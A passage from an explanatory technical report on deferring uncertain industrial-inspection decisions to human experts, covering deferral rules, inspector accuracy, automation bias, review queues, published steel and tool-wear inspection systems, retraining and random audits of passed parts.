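Feedback is also hard to obtain, because the system learns about the expert only from deferred cases whose answers someone later verifies. If it stops deferring to a tired inspector, it can't detect that the inspector has recovered after a break. Mou and colleagues suggest occasionally deferring a case to check. They also warn that employers could use records of an expert's performance to monitor workers, and that shifting cases away from a tired expert reduces human oversight when the model may be wrong.

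### Switching rules when the data change

A learned deferral rule relies on two predictions, one about the case and one about the expert, and both can fail on an unfamiliar input. For example, a system with no gears in its training data has no basis for estimating how well a particular inspector judges them.

Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) argue that a system should therefore switch between deferral rules depending on its epistemic uncertainty. Pearson's thesis describes one way to do this. For each class, the system estimates how common cases like the new one were in the training data. If the case is too unusual for every class, the system sends it directly to a person, normally the expert with the best average record. Otherwise, it uses learning to defer.

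A second method keeps a single rule but adjusts its estimates. As a case becomes less familiar, the estimated chance that an expert will be right moves towards that expert's average accuracy. This prevents the system from relying on a detailed prediction about the expert without data to support it.

Pearson tested both methods on synthetic applications for bank accounts that an earlier model had flagged as possible fraud. The experts were simulated too. A missed fraud cost about 18 times as much as a false alarm. To imitate a change in the data, he altered 20% of the test cases by increasing amounts. The table gives the average cost per 100 cases when five experts together reviewed 40% of them:

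| Change to the altered cases | Switching | Adjusted estimates | Ordinary learning to defer | Deferring the most unfamiliar cases | Deferring at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.18 | 5.17 | 5.55 | 5.39 | 5.70 |
| Medium | 5.25 | 5.41 | 5.84 | 5.71 | 6.04 |
| High | 4.83 | 5.48 | 5.89 | 5.75 | 6.08 |

Switching reduced costs by 18% compared with ordinary learning to defer when the changes were large, and by 7% when they were small. In a wider set of tests, ordinary learning to defer beat simply deferring unfamiliar cases about 94% of the time when changes were milder and review rates were 40% or 50%, but lost about 78% of the time when changes were medium or large. A plant whose products rarely change might benefit from a learned rule, while one that often introduces new parts would need a separate check for unfamiliar ones.

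The penalty for switching depends on how well people handle unfamiliar cases, and simulated experts can't provide evidence of that. The penalty shrank when the changes went from medium to large, probably because the system detected the altered cases more easily and the simulated experts still judged them well, but a real inspector who has never seen a gear may not know what a good one looks like.

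The choice to defer can itself be uncertain. If the station has an estimated 90% chance of being right and the expert 91%, the rule defers, even though a small error in either estimate would reverse the decision. Fang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer with an Uncertain Rejector via Conformal Prediction*, apply conformal prediction to the rule, so that it can output a set or an interval instead of a definite "defer" or "don't defer". They report safer decisions on image and hate speech tasks when this information is used in either of two ways, called abstention and consensus prediction in an earlier version of the paper. On an inspection line, if the set contains both the station and the expert, the part could go to a second inspector, or pass only if the station and the first inspector both accept it.

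## What the human does with a case handed over

The cost example assumed that the expert missed 20% of defective parts and rejected 5% of good ones. *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts* reports measured rates from an experiment by Sandia National Laboratories, in which 82 inspectors from the US nuclear weapons complex checked 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They caught 85% of the defective parts, compared with an industry average of 80%. But they also rejected 35% of the good parts, which is unusually high for visual inspection.

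With inspectors like these, deferral would barely pay for itself in the running example. The 500 parts deferred each day include 27 defective ones. If the station decided all 500 alone, its 7 escapes and 140 false rejects would cost 4,900. The inspectors would average about 4 escapes and 166 false rejects, which would cost about 4,680 including their time. Deferral would therefore save the plant about 220 a day, compared with 3,900 with a perfect expert.

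Repeat inspections of doubtful parts, guided by the inspectors' own confidence ratings, were neither an effective nor an efficient way to improve accuracy when See tested them.

### People and machines on engine blades

*Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022) tested 50 people who work in aircraft engine maintenance: 18 inspectors, 16 engineers and 16 assembly operators. They looked for nicks, dents, tears and other damage on compressor blades. Some images came from a borescope, a camera that inspectors insert into an assembled engine. For each task, a machine inspected the same set of blades:

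| Task | Blades or images | People's accuracy | People's time | Machine | Machine's accuracy | Machine's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs on a screen | 118 | 76.2% | 15.0 s | Image-processing software | 48.8% | 0.2 s |
| Borescope images | 20 | 63.8% | 20.7 s | AI software | 47.4% | 0.025 s |
| Blades held in the hand | 26 | 84.0% | 22.1 s | 3D scanner | 100% | 55 s |

The team deliberately chose many defects that inspectors often miss, so people would probably do better on a typical mix. The two software systems were also at a disadvantage. The researchers had built one to find damage on blade edges, so it often missed dents elsewhere. The other was a commercial prototype that received still images, although in practice it would receive video from changing angles. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the inspectors than about what current detectors can do.

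People were most accurate when they could hold the blade and feel its surface. The blades differed between tasks, so touch may not fully explain their higher accuracy. Still, the result supports giving the expert the part instead of the image that led to the uncertain prediction.

When operators saw the same blade twice, they made the same decision 82.5% of the time, but the reported agreement between operators was 15.4%. Two people choosing between "accept" and "reject" at random would agree about half the time, so the 15.4% is probably the share of blades on which all the operators agreed.

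An inspector has to find a mark and then decide whether it justifies rejecting the part. The paper cites earlier work by Drury and Sinclair on small steel cylinders, in which 56.8% of inspectors found low-contrast defects such as nicks and dents, but 24.8% of those who found them judged them acceptable. So 42.7% correctly rejected the part, although the paper gives this number as the share who got it wrong. A station can help with the search by marking the doubtful area, but the expert still has to judge what is there.

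### Rare defects, fatigue and time pressure

Inspectors usually miss a larger share of defects when defects are rare, because they come to expect good parts and need stronger evidence before they reject a part. In a simple model of this effect, each part gives the inspector an impression of how defective it looks, and the inspector rejects every part above a certain cut-off. The impressions of good and defective parts follow two overlapping bell curves. See's rates, with 85% of defective parts and 35% of good parts rejected, fit curves whose centres are 1.42 standard deviations apart. If the same inspectors raised their cut-off until they rejected only 5% of good parts, they would catch only 41% of defective ones, with no change in their eyesight or knowledge.

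Accuracy measured in a test may therefore not carry over to a production line. In the blade experiment, the software's reported error rates imply that about 78% of the photographs showed a defect. On a line where 2% of parts are defective, the same people would probably miss a larger share of the defects.

Detection also declines during long periods of monotonous searching, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *Human in the AI loop via xAI and Active Learning* reports that people labelling inspection images became less accurate over time, and attributes this to fatigue. The project could predict the accuracy of a person's later labels only by using images with known answers. It suggests mixing in computer-generated images for this purpose, which would also let a plant check whether an inspector is still paying attention.

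Experiments can understate such problems if they leave out the people who perform worst. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) recruited 30 participants for a simulated inspection of chocolate bars and replaced four of them. One had fallen asleep, one had misunderstood the task, and two had correctly judged fewer than 1% of the faulty items in one part of the test. These exclusions make sense for a study of how people use AI, but a plant's results include the decisions of tired inspectors.

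Inspectors under time pressure must choose between looking longer and keeping up with the line. In the blade experiment, people spent the most time on the parts they held and were also most accurate on them. But the task differed as well as the time, so the experiment does not show how many defects an inspector would miss if given half the time for each part.

### Fewer parts, but harder ones

In the running example, about one in 50 of all 10,000 parts is defective, compared with about one in 19 of the 500 parts deferred to the expert. This higher share of defects should make the expert a little more willing to reject parts. The deferred parts are also harder to judge. The station rejects 170 defective parts by itself, and these probably include most of the deep scratches that anyone would notice.

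Cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) gave people three classification tasks and found that those working without help did worse on cases where the model was less certain. The participants were members of the public, and the team had not planned this analysis in advance. In the blade experiment, low-contrast nicks and dents were also difficult for both the operators and the software. Curled blade tips were an exception, as the software for photographs found all of them while people missed 11%.

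An expert is likely to be less accurate on deferred parts than on ordinary ones, so engineers need to measure the expert's accuracy on the deferred parts.

The expert also gets less practice on ordinary parts and may lose track of what normal production looks like. Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025) warn in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* that workers who rely too much on automation can gradually lose the ability to question its decisions and diagnose problems. They base this on earlier research and on two years of workshops and interviews with manufacturers and technology providers, but they did not measure any loss of skill. Their proposed interface lets inspectors look up past cases and make spot checks as well as respond to alerts.

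A plant could also add to the expert's queue a random sample of the parts that the station passes. Checking 50 a day would take 50 minutes at one minute each. This would give the expert regular practice and serve as an audit of the station. But only 3 of the roughly 9,300 parts the station passes each day are escapes, so the expert would find one about every 60 days.

### Following the machine and overruling it

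People can rely on a machine too much or too little. *Smart In-Process Inspection in Human–Cyber–Physical Manufacturing Systems* (2024) calls these misuse and disuse, and links them to too much and too little trust. Automation bias is a form of misuse in which people accept a wrong output they would have recognised as wrong if working alone.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) measured how seeing an AI's predictions affected the decisions of 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician decided how to treat nine hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of these. For conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its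 predictions.

On an inspection line, automation bias can cancel the benefit of deferral. If the station displayed its guess for each of the 500 deferred parts and the expert always agreed, all 147 errors would remain and the plant would still pay for the 500 reviews.

Workers can also make results worse by overruling a machine that is right. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested this at a Siemens electronics factory. Workers from one shift each judged 200 product images, for a total of 9,600 judgements. All of them saw a picture of a faultless product and an AI quality score from 0 to 100. Half the design added a heat map, a coloured overlay that marks where the AI suspects a defect. The team ran a similar experiment with 113 radiologists, who looked for lung lesions on 50 X-rays each:

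| | AI alone | Person with score | Person with score and heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Factory workers** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 95.6% | 88.6% | 96.3% |
| Defects detected | 92.9% | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Correct AI predictions followed | – | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| **Radiologists** | | | |
| Balanced accuracy | 82.2% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Lesions detected | 71.4% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
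| Correct AI predictions followed | – | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | – | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Factory workers who saw only the score did worse than the AI would have done alone. Most of their mistakes probably came from overruling it. If the AI was right on 190 of the 200 images, a typical worker would have overruled about 12 correct predictions and accepted only one or two wrong ones.

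### What to show the expert

The workers and radiologists judged every image, but an expert in a deferring system sees only the cases on which the model is least reliable. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) studied what to show people in that situation. Participants looked for animals in 80 wildlife photographs that a model had deferred. Each person saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a note that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's prediction and 20 with both.

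People were more accurate when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. One plausible reason is that knowing about the deferral made them look more carefully. The prediction was of little use because the team had chosen photographs that the model got right only half the time. Participants had also practised on ten examples, nine of which the model got right, so they had reason to trust it too much on the deferred photographs. Showing the prediction might do less harm in a plant whose model is right on 70% of its deferred parts.

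Telling people that the model has deferred can make some errors more common, though. Jabbour and colleagues showed half of their clinicians the message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to be harmful. This recovered part of the lost accuracy, but the clinicians left more conditions untreated than they had without AI, particularly if they had never used AI in their practice. The equivalent in inspection is an escape, a defect that passes unnoticed, which is the more expensive kind of error.

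The clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction as a sign that there was nothing to treat. They had all confirmed beforehand that the AI might or might not have judged the condition to be present, so explaining this at the start of the session was not enough to prevent the shift. However, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for some of the change. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to withhold, selecting every wrong one and enough correct ones to make up about 11% of the total. An uncertainty score would let some wrong predictions through, so the benefit in practice would probably be smaller.

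The quality score, a confidence value, did not help the Siemens workers much on its own. Adding the heat map raised their balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points, and workers with and without it took about the same time, five seconds per image. The heat map seems to have helped them check the AI's reasoning, because they followed more correct predictions and overruled more wrong ones. The radiologists also followed more correct predictions but overruled fewer wrong ones, so for them the heat map may have made the AI more persuasive even when it was wrong.

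The Siemens experiment did not include workers without AI, so it can't show whether seeing the score was better than working without AI. It also doesn't show how well heat maps work on deferred parts, where the AI is more likely to highlight the wrong place. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* notes that highlighting can have drawbacks, according to research on visual cues. For example, a highlight that draws the inspector's eye to a harmless reflection could make a scratch elsewhere easier to miss.

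Another option is to show the person a prediction set, the list of possible answers that KnowNo uses to decide when a robot should ask. In their main trial, Cresswell and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to one of three tasks: naming an object shown for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. They also randomly assigned each person to receive no help, the model's three most likely answers, or a conformal prediction set, which was shorter when the model was more certain. The team matched the two kinds of list so that they contained the right answer equally often.

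In all three tasks, people with conformal sets were more accurate than people without help and people with three fixed answers. On the emotion task, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who saw three answers. With longer sets, accuracy on this task fell to 56.9%. The sets did not consistently make people faster.

This is good evidence that a list of varying length helps people more than one of fixed length, but it supports deferral less directly. The sets helped most when they contained a single answer, and a system like KnowNo would have acted on those cases without asking anyone. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer alone was more accurate than people with any kind of help. In an inspection that only sorts parts as good or defective, a doubtful part would have the set "good, defective", which gives the expert no new information. Sets are more promising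 where the expert has to name one of many defect types.

These experiments suggest that a pass-or-reject station should tell the expert that the model is unsure but hide the model's guess, at least until the expert has made a first decision. The message should also say plainly that the part may be defective, although these experiments did not test whether such wording prevents missed defects.

### Two human-robot inspection experiments from 2025

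*An Exploratory Study on Crack Detection in Concrete through Human-Robot Collaboration* (Kim, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a system intended for nuclear sites, where radiation limits how long people can work. Six participants used a joystick to drive a small wheeled robot around an enclosed area and counted cracks in printed pictures of concrete. Each person spent three minutes with a plain video feed and three minutes with a detector that drew boxes around suspected cracks. Half started with the detector.

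Average accuracy rose from 60% to 90%, and all six people did better with the detector. On a workload questionnaire scored from 0 to 10, mental demand fell from 7.8 to 3.2 and effort from 7.2 to 4.5. Frustration barely changed, from 5.0 to 4.8. Participants complained about false alarms, short display delays and unclear confidence information, even though the display showed a confidence score beside each box.

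The detector marked every crack it found, and the person watched the whole video. No threshold determined when to call for help, so the experiment tested joint work rather than selective deferral. It used six people, short trials and printed pictures, so the improvement is only a first indication, as the team acknowledges. The study does not report how many cracks the detector would have found alone, so it is unclear how much the people contributed.

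Sanjaya, Ahsan and colleagues (2025) used selective deferral in *An investigation of defect inspection performance through human-robot collaboration*. Their robot arm carries a camera over a tray of metal cases for solid-state drives. If the robot's confidence in a prediction is above a threshold, it classifies the case as good or defective. Otherwise, a screen prompts a person to inspect the case. The person puts it back in its slot to mark it good or removes it to mark it defective, and infrared sensors under the tray register the answer.

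The person can work without typing or pressing anything. The risk is that putting a case back counts as accepting it, even if the person got distracted after picking it up.

The team tried different thresholds and more difficult conditions, such as changed lighting. When its confidence was high, the robot processed over 1,600 cases an hour on its own. When it often needed the person, the pair processed more than 900. The researchers conclude that the combination outperforms both a person alone and a robot alone. Throughput alone cannot establish this, because a fast system may still pass defective cases. A plant would also need to know how many errors the person corrected and how many they introduced.

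### Reviews as a queue

At a 5% review rate, the station in the running example sends the expert 500 parts a day. Reviewing them at one minute each takes 8.3 hours, slightly more than a normal shift. If the line runs for ten hours and the plant always has one person at the review desk, 50 parts arrive each hour on average and the person can review 60.

This leaves some spare time, but parts still have to wait, because they do not arrive evenly and some take longer than others. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely, the long-run average wait is

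wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

where λ is the number of parts that arrive per hour and μ is the number the expert can review per hour. A small increase in the review rate can therefore lengthen the wait considerably:

| Review rate | Parts per hour | Share of the expert's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0% | 50 | 83% | 5 minutes |
| 5.5% | 55 | 92% | 11 minutes |
| 5.9% | 59 | 98% | 59 minutes |
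| 10.0% | 100 | More than 100% | Keeps growing |

If every review took exactly one minute, the waits would be half as long. The waits would be longer if doubtful parts arrived in batches, for instance after a tool broke.

On a line that makes 1,000 parts an hour, raising the share of parts sent for review from 5% to 10% makes the queue grow by 40 parts an hour, to 400 by the end of the day. The delay matters even if the plant has room to store the parts. If the first part with a new fault waits an hour for review, another 1,000 parts may have the same fault by the time the expert sees it.

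The expert could keep up by spending only 36 seconds on each part. Suppose this raises the expert's miss rate from 20% to 30%. An average of 2.7 more of the 27 defective parts that the station was already deferring would then escape, at a cost of 1,350. In the earlier risk-coverage example, even a perfect expert could save at most 1,300 in the second 500 reviews if they included two escapes. The extra reviews would therefore lose money even before the plant paid for them. The ten-point rise is an assumption, but a plant can measure the real figure by adding parts with known defects to the queue on busy and quiet days.

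The same limit applies to a person who helps several robots. If each robot asks six questions an hour and each answer takes two minutes, five robots fill the person's entire hour. The robots would spend much of their time waiting. A person who has been doing something else also needs time to understand what a robot was doing before it stopped, so counting only answering time underestimates the workload.

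### Which parts to send when time is short

When the expert has enough time, the station should defer every part for which a review saves more than it costs. When time is limited, it should start with the parts that save the most per minute:

saving per minute = (cost of the best automatic decision − expected cost of the expert's errors) / minutes needed

Take the fallible expert from the cost example and two parts that need different amounts of time:

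| Defect probability | Review time | Cost of the best automatic decision | Cost of the expert's errors | Saving per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 minute | 5.00 | 1.50 | 3.50 |
| 3% | 3 minutes | 9.70 | 3.49 | 2.07 |

At 2 per minute, both reviews are worth their cost. But if the expert has only three minutes left, reviewing three parts like the one in the top row saves 10.50, while reviewing the part in the bottom row saves 6.21. Ranking the parts by defect probability or by the cost of an automatic decision would put them in the wrong order.

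If all reviews take one minute, a shortage of time has the same effect as a higher price per review. Raising the price from 2 to 3 narrows the range in which the station should call this expert from 0.6–6.8% to 0.9–5.9%. The parts no longer reviewed are those for which an automatic pass or rejection was almost as good as a review.

Bondi and colleagues' system defers every case with a model score between two cut-offs. They search a grid for the pair of cut-offs that gives the human and model the highest combined accuracy without exceeding a maximum deferral rate. For the wildlife photographs, they chose a rate of 1%. They estimated from past records that deferring even this small share would make the combination more accurate than the model alone (97.2%) or a person alone (96.1%). But the estimate used labels from people who did not know that a model had deferred to them, and the team's own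 experiment showed that knowing this changes how people answer.

A cap on the average deferral rate does not prevent a backlog on a bad day, so the station also needs a rule for parts that the expert can't reach in time. Passing them all would keep the line moving but let through the defects that deferral was meant to catch. With the prices in the running example, the station should pass waiting parts with a defect probability below 1.96% and reject or set aside the others.

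## Complete inspection systems and their measured results

A complete inspection system combines a network, an uncertainty score, a threshold and a person, and usually some way of learning from the person's answers. Four published tests, one on worn cutting tools and three on steel surfaces, give enough detail to follow an image from the camera to the final decision. None of the tests had an inspector decide the deferred cases, and the researchers instead either assumed a perfect expert or counted every deferred error as caught.

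### Measuring wear on cutting tools

Cutting tools wear down as they shape metal, and a damaged edge leaves a poor surface on the workpiece. *An Uncertainty-based Human-in-the-loop System for Industrial Tool Wear Analysis* (2020) describes a system that measures this wear from photographs. Treiss, Walk and Kühl built it with Ceratizit, an Austrian toolmaker, using 213 images of tools the company's customers had worn out in production.

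The network assigns every pixel to one of four classes: background, flank wear (caused by friction), chipping (where particles have broken off) and built-up edge (where metal from the workpiece has stuck to the tool). The team measured quality with the Dice coefficient, which compares the pixels that the network assigns to a class with those that a person labelled:

Dice = 2 · shared pixels / (predicted pixels + labelled pixels)

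If the network marks 100 pixels as worn, a person marks 80, and both mark 60 of the same pixels, the Dice coefficient is 120/180, or 0.67. A perfect match scores 1.

On 51 test images, the network classified 97.7% of pixels correctly, but labelling every pixel as background would have scored 93.9%. The Dice coefficients were 0.70 for flank wear, 0.60 for built-up edge and only 0.24 for chipping. Chipping is small and rare, and if an image has none, a single pixel wrongly marked as chipped lowers the image's Dice coefficient for chipping to zero.

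The system decides which images to defer as follows:

1. It runs each image through the network 30 times with dropout switched on and averages the probabilities.
2. It calculates the entropy of every pixel.
3. For each type of wear, it averages the entropy over the pixels that the network assigned to that type. This gives three uncertainty scores per image.
4. A linear regression turns the three scores into an estimate of the image's average Dice coefficient.
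5. The images with the lowest estimates go to an expert, who labels them by hand.

The third step matters because most of each image is background. When the team averaged entropy over the whole image, its correlation with quality was only −0.34. For the separate types of wear, the correlations between uncertainty and quality ranged from −0.82 to −0.93.

The regression had an R² of 0.718, so it accounted for about 72% of the variation in quality between images. However, the team fitted it to the same 51 test images, so this figure measures how well it fits known results, not how well it predicts new ones. For a fairer test, the team refitted the regression on 30 of the images and used the other 21 to simulate deferral.

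The simulation assumed that the expert was always right, so each deferred image received a Dice coefficient of 1. Deferring the images with the lowest estimated quality gave better results than deferring images at random. To see why, suppose the 21 images average 0.63, like the full test set. Deferring five random images would raise the average to 0.72, while deferring five that average 0.40 would raise it to 0.77.

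The gain would be smaller with a real expert, because one person working alone would not always match the agreed labels. Even Ceratizit's specialists had to discuss the unclear images in groups of at least two when they created those labels. The uncertainty score also has a limitation. If the network misses a chip completely, it assigns no pixels to chipping, so the uncertainty for that class cannot be calculated.

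The simulation covers every review rate from zero to 100%, with none selected. The system measures wear and does not pass or reject anything, so there are no escapes to count.

### Two networks on one steel surface

In *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems*, Wiggerthale and Reich (2025) tested a system that uses disagreement between two networks as well as uncertainty. They used 1,800 images of hot-rolled steel with six types of defect. They trained each network on a different half of the training images so that the two would be less likely to make the same mistakes.

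The system flagged an image if the networks disagreed or if either was too uncertain. It raised 32 warnings about 22 of 144 images, a review rate of 15%. After the researchers improved one of the networks and added limits on brightness, the system had a combined accuracy of 98.65%. They reported that it flagged every wrong prediction and that no defective part passed.

The test could not support the second claim because every image showed a defect, so the networks could only confuse one type of defect with another. The first claim is based on very few errors, about two if the final test used the same 144 images. A system that flags only half of its errors on average would still flag both in one test out of four.

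Two peer reviewers raised similar objections when the researchers submitted this work to a journal. According to the review record of *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework*, one asked what evidence supported the words "highly reliable", and both considered the dataset too small and too far from factory conditions. The researchers then repeated the work on a public set of 12,568 labelled images of steel from production. These include surfaces without defects as well as four types of defect, so escapes (defective surfaces passed as defect-free) became possible.

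*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* describes the new version, published in December 2025. An image would pass through it like this:

1. The system checks that the image is greyscale and has the right dimensions.
2. Two networks, ResNet18 and EfficientNet-B0, each predict a class and an uncertainty score.
3. The system flags the image if the networks disagree, if either score is above its threshold, or if the brightness is outside the range set for the predicted class.
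4. An operator decides the flagged images. The system decides the others.

The researchers set the initial uncertainty thresholds from the scores of correct predictions, using the upper fence of a box plot. This is normally the 75th percentile plus 1.5 times the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If those percentiles were 0.01 and 0.05, for example, the threshold would be 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.11. This method needs no cost estimates, so the thresholds don't reflect the cost of an escape. The researchers recommend adjusting them to the risk.

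The first networks were right on about 88% and 85% of the images. Together, the flags marked 1,665 images for review. About 34% of these had unusual exposure, compared with 2.4% of the unflagged images. The researchers therefore retrained the networks with altered images and difficult examples, which raised their accuracies to about 97% and 98%.

In the final test, the combined accuracy was about 96%. This is lower than either network's own accuracy, probably because an image counts as correct only if both networks are right. Six wrong predictions went unflagged. Four were on good surfaces, and the other two were on defective parts that would have passed inspection.

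### How much the six missed errors prove

The published numbers allow an estimate of the test set's size. Training used at most 5,000 of the 12,568 labelled images and validation used 1,000, which leaves at least 6,568. The study reports the two defective parts as about 0.03% of the total, which implies no more than about 8,000 images. At 96% accuracy, a test set of this size would have roughly 260 to 320 errors, so the flags caught about 98% of them.

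Much of this success comes from automatically flagging every image on which the two networks disagree. An error can get past this check only if both networks give the same wrong answer. With error rates of 3% and 2%, if the networks' mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 0.06% of images, or four or five in this test. Six errors got past all the flags, which suggests that the networks shared some mistakes even though they were trained on different images.

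The 1,665 images flagged before retraining correspond to a review rate of 21% to 25%. The final rate may be lower because the networks had improved, but the study reports only the missed errors for that stage. A plant can't judge the result without that rate, because it determines the inspectors' workload. At one minute per part, a station that flagged a quarter of 10,000 parts a day would give inspectors about 42 hours of work each day.

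The researchers also used the test images to find the weaknesses of the first networks. They noticed the exposure problem, corrected it and then tested the new networks on the same images. The final accuracy is therefore probably somewhat better than it would be on new images. The bias could be larger if the difficult examples used for retraining also came from the test set, because the networks would then have been trained on some of the images used to test them.

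In one of the study's experiments, the researchers showed ResNet18 only the most relevant pixels of each image and gradually added more. Its uncertainty was about 0.05 with 5% of the pixels, rose to 0.28 with about 25%, and fell back to 0.05 as more were added. The network has no class for "can't identify", so the low score at 5% means that it was confidently choosing "no defect" or one of the four defects, although the researchers interpret it as certainty that the image can't be identified. The uncertainty flag might therefore also miss a camera fault that removed most of an image, and the plant would then depend on the brightness check.

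The system has not run on a production line. The researchers told the reviewers that they had no industrial partner, and they list speed and acceptance by operators as open questions. They also assumed that experts correct every flagged error. The expert from the cost example, who misses 20% of defective parts, would pass 20 of every 100 flagged defective parts. Such mistakes could easily let through more defective parts than the two that the flags missed.

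### 237 reviews to catch two errors

*RobustDefect-LLM*, from August 2026, uses the same six-defect steel images as the first test by Wiggerthale and Reich. A single network classifies each image. If its highest probability is at least 0.90, a fixed rule accepts steel with scratches, rejects steel with patches or rolled-in scale, and sends steel with any of the other three defects for rework. A language model, which can't change the decision, then writes a report, and the software checks the report against the recorded result.

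Of the 270 test images, 237 went to human review, including both of the network's errors. Neither error would have let a seriously flawed part through. The network mistook one inclusion for a pitted surface, but the rule sends both defect types to rework, so the action would have been correct. It also mistook one scratch for an inclusion, which would have led to unnecessary rework, so the 237 reviews prevented one wrong action in total.

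The review rate was so high because the network was underconfident. Its highest probability averaged 80%, although it was right on 99.3% of the images:

| Highest probability | Images | Average | Correct | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.60 | 14 | 50.6% | 12 | Human review |
| 0.60 to 0.90 | 223 | 79.9% | 223 | Human review |
| 0.90 or more | 33 | 93.1% | 33 | Automatic |

A threshold of 0.60 would have caught both errors with only 14 reviews. But this was only knowable from the test results, and choosing a threshold using the test images would make the system look better than it is. The validation images could have revealed the underconfidence beforehand, and temperature scaling might have corrected it.

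Sending so many images to review also left too few automatic decisions to estimate their error rate precisely. There were no errors among the 33 automatic decisions, but the upper limit of the study's 95% confidence interval for the error rate was 10.6%. With no errors among 256 automatic decisions, the same calculation would give an upper limit of 1.4%.

The system also requires the two highest probabilities to differ by at least 0.10 before it makes an automatic decision. This condition has no effect, because when the highest probability is at least 0.90, the others add up to at most 0.10, so the difference is always at least 0.80.

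The team also tested the network on images with added blur, noise and changes in brightness. Its accuracy fell from 99.3% to 87.8% at the mildest level and to 38.5% at the next. The team did not report how many of these new errors would have gone to review. That number matters more for deferral than the fall in accuracy, because a less accurate network can still be safe if its confidence falls too.

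### The four tests compared

| Test | Images | Share sent to review | Wrong predictions not sent | Escapes | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wear, 2020 | 21 | Every rate from 0% to 100% | Not counted | Not applicable | Simulated, always right |
| Steel, six defects, November 2025 | 144 | 15% before retraining | 0 | Impossible, as every surface had a defect | None |
| Steel with good surfaces, December 2025 | About 6,600 to 8,000 | 21% to 25% before retraining | 6 | 2 | None |
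| Steel, six defects, August 2026 | 270 | 88% | 0 | Impossible, as every surface had a defect | None |

Only the December 2025 test could measure escapes, and its results do not include the corresponding final review rate. A system can reduce either number by increasing the other, so a plant needs both from the same test. It also needs to know how often the reviewers were right.

The ZF station comes closer to real conditions because it ran for months on a production line and an operator rechecked the springs it rejected. But ZF's published error rates cover only the software, not the operator's later decisions.

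### Retraining on reviewed cases

When an expert judges a deferred part, the plant gets a new labelled image without extra labelling work. Engineers can add these images to the training data and retrain the network, which should then be less uncertain about similar parts and defer fewer of them. ZF's results suggest that updating helps, since the model its team kept updating made fewer errors on recent springs than the version first installed.

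*Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* applies the same idea before a plant has a finished model. At first, the interface labels every image as good, and the operator changes the label on defective ones. After a few images of each defect, a simple network suggests labels and the operator corrects them. In a simulation with five classes, the researchers started with 75 images and retrained the network after every 50 new ones. They needed to label about 460 of 975 images by hand, and the network's accuracy rose from about 40% to 80%.

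The simulation took every label from a finished data set, so it did not include defects that an operator overlooks. On a real line, the interface would save an overlooked defect as an example of a good part.

Another weakness of retraining on deferred parts is that the station gets no new labels for the parts it classifies without the expert. In the running example, the expert labels 500 parts a day but never sees the three escapes among the parts that the station passes. Suppose those escapes have a new kind of faint stain that the network classifies as a reflection with high confidence. None of the stained parts goes to the expert, so retraining doesn't correct the error. It could even increase the network's confidence if the expert correctly labels some real reflections as good.

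Engineers might try to fill the gap by using the station's own decisions as labels. After 100 days, the training data would include 300 defective parts labelled as good and 5,600 good parts labelled as defective. The station correctly rejects about 17,000 defective parts in the same period, so a quarter of its "defective" labels would be wrong.

The expert's labels can be poor too. The 500 deferred parts include 27 defective ones. An expert who misses 20% of defects and rejects 5% of good parts would label about 45 of the 500 as defective each day, and more than half of those would be good. Checking these 45 parts again would take less than an hour and remove most of the wrong "defective" labels, but it would not find the five or so defective parts that the expert labelled as good.

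A retrained network also needs a new threshold. If its uncertainty scores are lower overall, the old threshold will defer fewer parts whether or not the network has become more accurate. Engineers can't check this using only the deferred parts, because those are not typical of production.

### Random audits of passed parts

A plant can check the parts that nobody reviews by having someone carefully inspect a random sample of them. *Operationalizing the R4VR-Framework* recommends checking random predictions regularly, for example once per shift, but does not say how many. The number depends on what the plant wants to be able to claim.

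Suppose a share p of the passed parts is defective. The probability that a random sample of n passed parts contains no defects is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 0.1%, the plant needs a sample so large that a rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

The plant therefore has to inspect 2,995 passed parts, or about 3,000, without finding a defect. Stricter claims need larger samples:

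| Escape rate to rule out | Passed parts to inspect without finding a defect | Working days at 50 parts a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 |
| 0.05% | 5,990 | 120 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 600 |

Here the escape rate is the share of passed parts that are defective, not the share of defective parts that pass. A rate of 0.1% is about what the station in the running example had before deferral, when it passed 10 of its 200 defective parts, or 5%, each day. To catch 99% of its defects, the station would need an escape rate of about 0.02%.

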